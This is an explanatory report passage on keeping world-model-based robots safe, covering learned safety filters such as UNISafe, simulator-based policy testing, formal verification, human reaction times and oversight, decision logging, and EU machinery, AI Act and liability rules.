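Engineers can write a margin for collisions by hand, as a distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted to prevent failures that are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to describe in equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. They labelled camera images as safe or failed, and trained a classifier to estimate $\ell$ from the latent state. They then trained networks to estimate $V$ and choose fallback actions, using outcomes predicted by the world model so that the robot didn't have to cause further spills.

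In a simulation where a car had to avoid an obstacle, the result could be compared with an exact solution. The car started from 250 states in which a crash was avoidable. The learned fallback policy, which used only an image and the car's heading, avoided the crash in 240 of them. A version that received the car's true position avoided it in 246.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The researchers ran 50 trials with a Dreamer policy alone, with their filter, and with SQRL, another filter, which blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold.

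| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With the latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

In one recorded failure, $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect the toppled blocks until step 28. This early warning is the main advantage of a filter over an alarm that detects only the failure itself.

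On a real robot arm, the task was to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The researchers deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which people sealed the bag's opening and lifted it by the closed end, so nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials. The filter reduced this to 4, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. A good policy spilled a single Skittle in 15 trials, with or without the filter.

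The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues think the image encoder encoded them as similar to the Skittles bags, while the world model, trained on 1,300 recordings of one bag, mispredicted how the M&M's bags would move. They describe any assurance from such a filter as relative to its training data, since the robot tries to avoid failure in the world as its model represents it.

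### How a wrong prediction certifies an unsafe action

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model of a simulated car on recordings that never showed the car inside a certain hazard. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into the hazard, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side. A safety filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

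Such errors are especially dangerous because $V$ takes the maximum over actions, so a state where every action leads to disaster looks safe if the model gets just one of them wrong. If the model correctly predicts disaster for 99 possible actions and wrongly predicts safety for the hundredth, the filter approves the state and selects the hundredth action as its fallback. This is another case of model exploitation, but here the filter's own search finds the model's error.

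Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar doesn't solve the problem, because the wrongly predicted safe state looks normal. In a version of the car test, this kind of check passed 44% of the unsafe states. UNISafe, a filter by Seo and colleagues, instead measures uncertainty about the transition from one state to the next. It trains several small networks to predict the next latent state and counts it as a failure when their predictions differ strongly, even if the predicted state looks safe. Its error rate on the same test was 5%.

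UNISafe sets its threshold for disagreement using recordings held back from training. In most of the tests, the method guarantees that at least 95% of new recordings of the same kind will have at least 95% of their steps below the threshold. This limits how often the filter treats a familiar action as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a danger, which is what a supervisor would most like to know.

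The researchers compared UNISafe with the earlier filter, which they call LatentSafe, in simulations from 1,000 random starts. In each, an arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
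| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating chance from ignorance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last row shows why the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters. A filter that reacts to both has slightly fewer failures, but it interferes with half of all actions and often prevents the robot from finishing.

A real robot arm then had to pull a block from a Jenga tower without knocking the tower down. The researchers replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had ended in a collapse. The tower still fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe.

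A filter can also make a robot less safe. When the researchers repeated the simulated block task with a policy that imitated demonstrations, the policy failed in 44% of trials by itself, 51% with LatentSafe and 15% with UNISafe. LatentSafe tended to overrate unfamiliar actions, so its fallback may sometimes have been worse than the action it replaced.

These results also help compare a soft penalty for uncertainty, as in MOPO, with a hard limit. A policy trained with a soft penalty failed in 63% of trials on the block task. Adding UNISafe, which enforces a hard limit, reduced the failure rate to 26%, but a third of the trials then ended unfinished.

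Measuring uncertainty helps more when the training data leave more out. In the car test, UNISafe was much better than LatentSafe at telling safe states from unsafe ones when the data included only 50 random drives, some of which ended in a crash. With 500 such drives, both were right about 97% of the time. Collecting more failures can therefore reduce the need to measure uncertainty, but few people would want to do so when a failure means a robot injuring someone.

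### Putting the limit into the policy

Designers can also train a policy to avoid harm. *SafeDreamer* (2023) adapts Dreamer by training one network to predict future reward and another to predict future harm, such as collisions. The policy learns in the world model's simulations to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the harm. The weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes during training. In methods of this kind, it usually rises while harm exceeds a chosen limit and falls when harm is below it, so designers don't have to guess the right weight. The trained policy can act directly, or a planner can search for actions that balance reward and safety.

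A budget of this kind usually limits average cost. If breaking a glass has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01 per run, a policy that breaks one glass every hundred runs stays within the budget. Wang and colleagues warn that a planner can satisfy a limit on average cost while allowing a few severe violations. A safety filter tests every action, which is closer to what people usually mean by "don't hit the glass". It can also supervise a policy that someone else trained, whereas SafeDreamer's cost limit applies only to the policy trained with it.

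### Testing before deployment

A filter acts at the last moment, but developers would rather find a dangerous habit before the robot leaves the laboratory. Testing for one on real hardware can hurt people or destroy equipment. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* used a video world model to test policies instead. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 video generator on robot recordings to predict the views from four cameras, given a sequence of planned robot positions. A policy received the predicted images, chose its next movements, and then received new images. People watched each eight-second video and marked it as a success or a failure.

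To test unfamiliar conditions, the researchers edited the opening picture, for example by adding a coloured cloth, a soft toy or a new object to pick up, and then built matching scenes on real tables. The simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would lower their strongest policy's success rate the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. Predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.86. On average, the largest difference in real success rates that the simulator ranked in the wrong order was only 6 percentage points.

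The researchers also found hazards with the same method. They used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to select scenes in which the danger was clear only from the picture and the instruction together. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot in the video touched a person's hand on its way to the block. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The researchers recreated both scenes with real props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

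These examples don't establish how often the simulator detects hazards. Developers can confirm a hazard that appears in the simulator by staging it safely, as the researchers did. If no hazard appears, the policy may be safe or the simulator may have missed it. The researchers report that small objects in close contact remain difficult to simulate, and that an extra object sometimes appeared from nowhere. An eight-second video also can't show a danger that takes a minute to develop.

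Newer simulators agree even more closely with real results. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world ranking of eight robot policies, based on 4,188 simulated runs. But the predicted success rates can be wrong even when the correlation is high. If three policies really succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and a simulator predicts 45%, 40% and 35%, the correlation is 1. A simulator could also rank policies perfectly on ordinary tasks while missing every collision with a transparent glass. A high correlation is therefore good evidence for choosing between policies, but much weaker evidence that the chosen policy is safe.

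Self-driving cars most need this kind of test for very rare events. Waymo (2026) announced its Waymo World Model in February. The company adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to generate both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements its cars use to judge distance. Engineers can change a scene by describing it in words, rearranging the road and other vehicles, or making the car drive differently. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant on the road and a truck facing the wrong way.

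Waymo's model can also replay a recorded drive and then depart from it, for instance to test whether a car that gave way could safely have continued. Ordinary recordings can't provide this action-conditioned prediction. Older simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images break down when the new route differs too much from the original, because they lack images of what the car would have encountered. Waymo's model generates the missing scenery.

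Waymo says that simulating such events creates a more rigorous safety benchmark, but its announcement gives no figures for how closely the simulated drives match real ones. Engineers can make that comparison for ordinary traffic, because the company has data from nearly 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving. The comparison is much harder for a tornado, because there may be no lidar recording of one. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026) identifies the central question for the technology as whether a simulation matches reality closely enough to train or test another system.

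### Proving safety within a model

Tests cover only the situations that somebody tries. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of methods that would give stronger assurance. The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview with co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, names the three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
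- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Ideally the verifier produces a mathematical proof that others can check. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. They want developers to have to show that a system is safe if it exceeds some level of risk or capability. They argue that their approach could plausibly make it feasible to show this while keeping such systems competitive.

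The box and the glass show what a proof could look like. After the arm stops, friction brings the box to rest within a distance

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the box, $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 cm per second, with $\mu$ at least 0.2, $d$ is at most about 0.6 cm. The specification says that the box must never touch the glass. If the filter always stops the arm while the gap is at least 1 cm, the verifier can prove that the system meets the specification.

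The proof is about the model, and the real table may differ from it. If someone spills oil and $\mu$ falls to 0.05, the box slides 2.3 cm and breaks the glass, even though the proof is still correct. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that a formal guarantee applies only under its assumptions about the state, dynamics, uncertainty, constraints and possible disturbances.

A defender of the approach has reasonable answers. The engineer can assume the worst plausible friction and stop the arm 2.5 cm away, which makes the robot less efficient but accounts for the oil. Sensors can monitor how far the box slides and halt the arm if the assumption fails. A proof also has to list its assumptions, so a critic can find the one about friction and challenge it, whereas the assumptions behind a neural network that has passed a thousand tests are not written down.

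These answers are strongest where the physics is simple. Nakamura and colleagues used a learned model because they considered it extremely difficult to write equations for a soft bag, loose sweets and a gripper. A verifier could still prove something about their learned model, but the proof wouldn't cover a stiffer bag that the model mispredicts. People are even harder to model, since no one has a reliable equation for when a child will reach across the table. The specification can also leave something out, as when a proof shows that the box never touches the glass but doesn't cover the phone next to it.

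The approach therefore seems most promising for narrow jobs in controlled places, such as moving boxes in a fenced-off part of a warehouse. For a household robot, engineers would first have to build the accurate world model that the proof assumes.

### When the planner and the checker share a mistake

Adding a checker helps most when it fails in different cases from the planner. Suppose each misses 1% of hazards. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one hazard in 10,000 gets past both. But if half of the planner's mistakes involve objects like the transparent glass, which a checker using the same camera would also miss, then at least one hazard in 200 gets past both, or 50 times as many.

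Wang and colleagues call this common-mode failure and associate it with models that share data or internal representations. They also write that how useful a simulator is as an evaluator depends on how independent it is from the system it evaluates, and on whether it covers the conditions in which that system will work. The table gives an example for each thing a planner and its checker might share.

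| What they share | A mistake both can make | What would help reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Both predict an escape that doesn't exist | A model with a different design, or hand-written physics |
| Training data | Neither has data on a stiffer bag | New recordings from another source, including failures |
| Camera | Neither detects a transparent glass | A touch sensor or a suitable depth sensor |
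| Definition of failure | Neither counts a pinched cable as damage | Hazards listed by people outside the project |

Most of the systems above are only partly independent. UNISafe uses separate networks to measure uncertainty, but they learn from the same recordings and latent states as the world model they check. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may not reflect the model's true uncertainty, and that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation. Google DeepMind's test was more independent in one important respect, because the researchers compared the simulator with real trials.

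Making a checker fully independent of the planner takes a lot of resources and may not always be worthwhile. A filter that shares the planner's world model can still catch mistakes caused by a cost function that omitted the glass, because it applies its own definition of failure to the same forecast, but it can't catch errors in the forecast itself. Designers can therefore start by asking which kind of mistake is more likely and make the checker independent in that respect.

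A checker can also introduce errors into the planner's training data. Suppose the planner proposes the straight path, the filter stops the arm, and the glass doesn't break. If the log records the proposed push alongside the intact glass, a world model trained on that log will learn that the push is safe. Wang and colleagues recommend deciding whether the model should predict the effects of the robot's actions alone or those of the robot and filter together. If it predicts the effects of the robot's actions alone, the log has to record the action the robot carried out. Otherwise, a filter that works well could gradually make the planner more dangerous, and people might discover this only when the filter fails.

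### What such checks can support

Even a good check supports only a limited claim. Wang and colleagues argue that every safety claim should state the operating conditions, the version of the system, how the researchers measured the effect, and how close the measurement came to real harm. By this standard, the Skittles experiment supports the claim that one filter reduced spills by one bad policy, with one kind of bag, from 11 trials in 15 to 4. It doesn't show that the filter makes household robots safe. Wang and colleagues add that a filter can keep behaviour within limits without certifying the learned model behind it. The model's defects may remain undiagnosed because the filter prevents them from causing harm.

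Zou (2026), a researcher at the University of York, reaches a similar conclusion from safety engineering in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. Zou distinguishes prediction from *assurance*, which means justified confidence that a system will stay acceptably safe in its intended setting. World models are usually trained for prediction, and they often don't include the assumptions, uncertainty limits and safety constraints that an engineer needs for an assurance argument.

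Identifying causes is a particular problem. A model might learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how this car's safety changes if the fog thickens or a sensor degrades. As with the recordings of people pushing a box, a correlation may give the wrong answer. Zou proposes developing models that represent causes and operating limits explicitly. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) suggests only that extending conventional safety methods may close some of the gaps, although its authors favour the approach.

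Zou also points out that a deployed vehicle has to keep checking whether the conditions assumed in its safety tests still hold. UNISafe includes a simple version of such a check. If the prediction for even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for help. In the Jenga experiment, the arm carried on when one block changed colour, because the networks' predictions still agreed, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. Halting to wait for help is usually safe for an arm beside a wooden tower, but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, which would need a fallback that remains safe when its own predictions are unreliable.

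## What must people know, and how fast, to stop a planning robot?

To stop a robot, a person has to notice the danger, decide to act and press a button, and then the robot needs time to brake. In a 2000 review of driving studies, the psychologist Marc Green found that drivers take about 0.75 seconds to brake when they expect to have to, and about 1.5 seconds when a hazard surprises them. DreamZero-Flash generates about seven chunks of actions a second, or about five in 0.75 seconds and ten in 1.5 seconds.

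The distance an arm travels before it stops is

$$D = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ is the time between the first sign of danger and the stop command, and $a$ is how quickly it brakes. The table assumes that the arm slows by 5 metres per second every second, and that an automatic stop reacts in 0.1 seconds.

| Arm speed | Automatic stop | Person expecting trouble | Surprised person |
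|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm per second | 2 cm | 11 cm | 23 cm |
| 25 cm per second | 3 cm | 19 cm | 38 cm |
| 1 m per second | 20 cm | 85 cm | 160 cm |

The first row gives the speed of the box on the straight path. At that speed, a surprised operator has to start reacting while the box is still 23 cm from the glass. To stop within 10 cm, the arm could move at up to 62 cm per second with the automatic stop, but at less than 7 cm per second with a surprised operator.

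A forecast can warn the operator early, but it has to reach far enough ahead. DreamZero-Flash's chunks cover 1.6 seconds and take about 0.15 seconds to compute. If the end of a chunk showed a collision, a surprised operator would press the button about 1.65 seconds after the camera image, just too late. An operator who expected trouble would have about 0.7 seconds to spare, if the predicted image was clear and correct.

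Approving every chunk in advance is also impractical. The four-second straight path takes 28 chunks, so an operator who spent five seconds on each would need more than two minutes. If the robot carried out each 1.6-second chunk in full, three approvals would be enough, but the robot would be acting on old images much of the time.

### What people can supervise instead

People can make the slow decisions before the robot starts and leave the fast ones to automatic limits. An operator can approve the goal, mark the areas the arm may enter, and set its maximum speed and force. The operator can also set conditions that stop the arm automatically, such as a hand entering the marked area or the box being more than 2 cm from its predicted position. These limits don't prevent all harm, because a force limit protects a person's hand better than a glass, and marking areas protects the glass only if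 somebody knew to leave it outside them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, divides the work in a similar way. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must keep it within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times. Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or both. A remote supervisor may only start or stop such a machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must alert the supervisor to impending danger and also perform its safety functions by itself. The regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup that can't replace other safeguards.

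Stopping a robot can also cause harm. An arm that drops a pan of hot water when someone presses the stop button makes things worse. The regulation requires that a machine not drop what it is holding, so designers have to decide in advance how the robot can stop safely during each job.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", which often follows false alarms. They used "abuse" for automating a job without regard for what it leaves people to do, and asking someone to approve seven chunks a second would be a good example. Disuse is a risk for safety filters. UNISafe intervened so often in one simulated task that an operator alerted each time would probably soon ignore the alerts.

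An experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) shows how misuse develops. Volunteers carried out two flight tasks by hand while an automatic system watched for engine faults, and they had to catch the faults it missed. They caught 82% of these when the system's reliability varied, but only 33% when it stayed constant. People who had only the engines to watch did much better, which suggests that one operator should not supervise several robots while doing other work.

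The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 because its officers mistook a predicted position for a measured one. The cable to the ship's satellite-navigation antenna had come loose, so the receiver estimated the ship's position from its heading and speed, much like a rollout that receives no new observations. The ship ended up about 17 miles off course. The autopilot compared the receiver's position with its own estimate, but it had calculated that estimate the same way, so the two positions matched. US investigators listed the officers' over-reliance on the automated system among the causes.

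Displays of a robot's intended path can help when they are accurate. Eric Rosen and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movements would hit blocks on a table. People who saw the planned motion overlaid on the real arm through a mixed-reality headset were 16% more accurate and took 62% less time than those using the next best method. The experiment tested whether people understood the display, but not whether they would notice errors in it. People may often miss such errors, judging by the volunteers who mistook failures for successes in a world model's predicted clips.

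Practice with faulty plans might help operators stay alert. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray screening for this purpose, and a robot's developers could show operators an occasional faulty plan while the arm is locked. There seems to be no published test of this with learned world models. The Machinery Regulation calls for manufacturers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which is a reason not to depend on a person watching forecasts all day.

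### Records that explain a decision

People have much more time to review a decision afterwards, but they can do so only if the robot has kept the right data. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* lists much of what a record may need, including the sensor data, software versions, proposed action, safety layer's decision, motor command and any intervention. A planner's record also needs its forecasts and the scores it gave them.

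| What to record | What it would show about the broken glass |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, with exact times | Whether the robot's camera could detect the glass |
| Versions of the world model, cost function and controller | Which software made the choice |
| The goal and the limits in force | What people had told the robot to do |
| Predicted results and costs of the chosen plan and its closest rivals | Whether prediction, scoring or selection failed |
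| Proposed action, filter decision and motor command | Whether the filter changed the action and the motors obeyed |
| Human interventions and the robot's response | Whether someone tried to stop the arm, and when |

A search can produce many thousands of forecasts for each decision, so storing them all would take a lot of space. Developers can instead store the starting state and the random numbers used in the search, then recompute the forecasts with the same software. This works only if they keep the old model and it gives the same results when rerun.

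A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows the value of such records. An Uber test car hit a woman walking a bicycle across the road. US investigators learned from its logs that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". With each change, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path until too late. Investigators could not have learned this from a video of the crash alone. The safety driver also had several seconds to brake but was looking at a phone.

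The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires less than the table lists. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year. A log of interventions and safety-software versions must cover five years. Both requirements exist only to let a national authority check that the machine complies. If the planner is not part of a safety system, the regulation doesn't clearly require a record of its forecasts or of the detour it rejected. Stanford Law School also recommends recording near misses, because they can reveal a hazard before anyone is hurt.

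### What the rules require

The Machinery Regulation applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. It comes close to requiring a plan display. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why", in a form they can understand. The regulation sets no method for checking that the stated reason is the real one.

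It also leaves open which machines count as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that a trained model can qualify even if it stops learning before the machine is sold. This reading has no official force, but it matters because many robots run models that no longer change.

According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess safety components and embedded systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform safety functions. A learned safety filter would probably need this assessment, but a learned planner for a robot behind a conventional fence might not, even though it chooses the robot's every movement.

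The EU's AI Act also used to apply to such machines. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products governed mainly by their own legislation. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in other regulated products. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, under an article reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

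Those requirements include logging, accuracy, incident reporting and human oversight. The Act's article on oversight mentions automation bias and requires that people be able to interrupt the system. But the list the Commission must follow omits the article that requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent, trained people. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared.

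ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the finished application, including the workspace and safeguards. The standard includes measures such as stopping functions, force limits, and minimum distances between a moving robot and a person. An engineer can check all of these without examining the planner.

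Cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane fall under a separate set of rules, UN Regulation No. 157. When such a car signals the driver to take over, it normally has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds before it begins an emergency manoeuvre to stop. This is far longer than a braking reaction because a driver who has been doing something else first has to understand the traffic.

The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles come closest to regulating a learned world model. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence of safety, but they must show that the simulator is credible. That requirement would apply to a world model used for testing, but not to the forecasts a car uses to choose its path. None of these rules sets an accuracy standard specifically for a machine's predictions about its own actions. They mostly regulate the finished machine, so a manufacturer can't avoid them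 by changing the planner's design.

### Who is responsible

Several companies may have contributed to the arm that breaks the glass, and each controls something the others don't.

| Party | What it can do | What it might have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the world model | Document the training data, tests and known failures | The model had rarely seen transparent objects |
| Robot maker | Provide sensors, reliable stopping and records | The camera could not detect glass |
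| Integrator, who builds the finished installation | Set the limits and test the whole system | Nobody tested the arm with glass on the table |
| Operator's organisation | Train staff, respect the limits and control updates | Staff put glasses in an area meant for boxes |

Stanford Law School recommends assigning these duties before deployment, in agreements that cover access for testing, retention of evidence, notice of updates, and who may suspend the system. It also says the organisation using the robot must understand the whole product well enough to judge its risks, no matter how many suppliers are involved.

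The European Union's Machinery Regulation places most duties on the manufacturer of the finished machine. A robot arm sold without a specific application may count as "partly completed machinery", in which case the integrator who turns it into a working installation usually becomes the manufacturer. A company that sells a learned safety filter separately can count as the manufacturer of a safety component. A company that supplies only a general-purpose world model has no comparable role under the regulation, so the integrator may depend on a contract to get the information it needs.

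The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so the maker of a defective world model could be liable for damage along with the robot's manufacturer. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if a company refuses. The directive covers a glass broken at home but not one used only for work.

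Responsibility can also fall on the person with the least control over the design. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little about automation complacency.

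Downloadable models such as Praxis-1 make it easier for a robot's owner to become its legal manufacturer. Under the Machinery Regulation, an owner can become the manufacturer by installing a planner that the original manufacturer didn't foresee, if it creates a hazard that requires new guards and changes to the safety controls. If the planner only makes the arm more likely to break glasses, and people need no new protection, the owner might not become the manufacturer.
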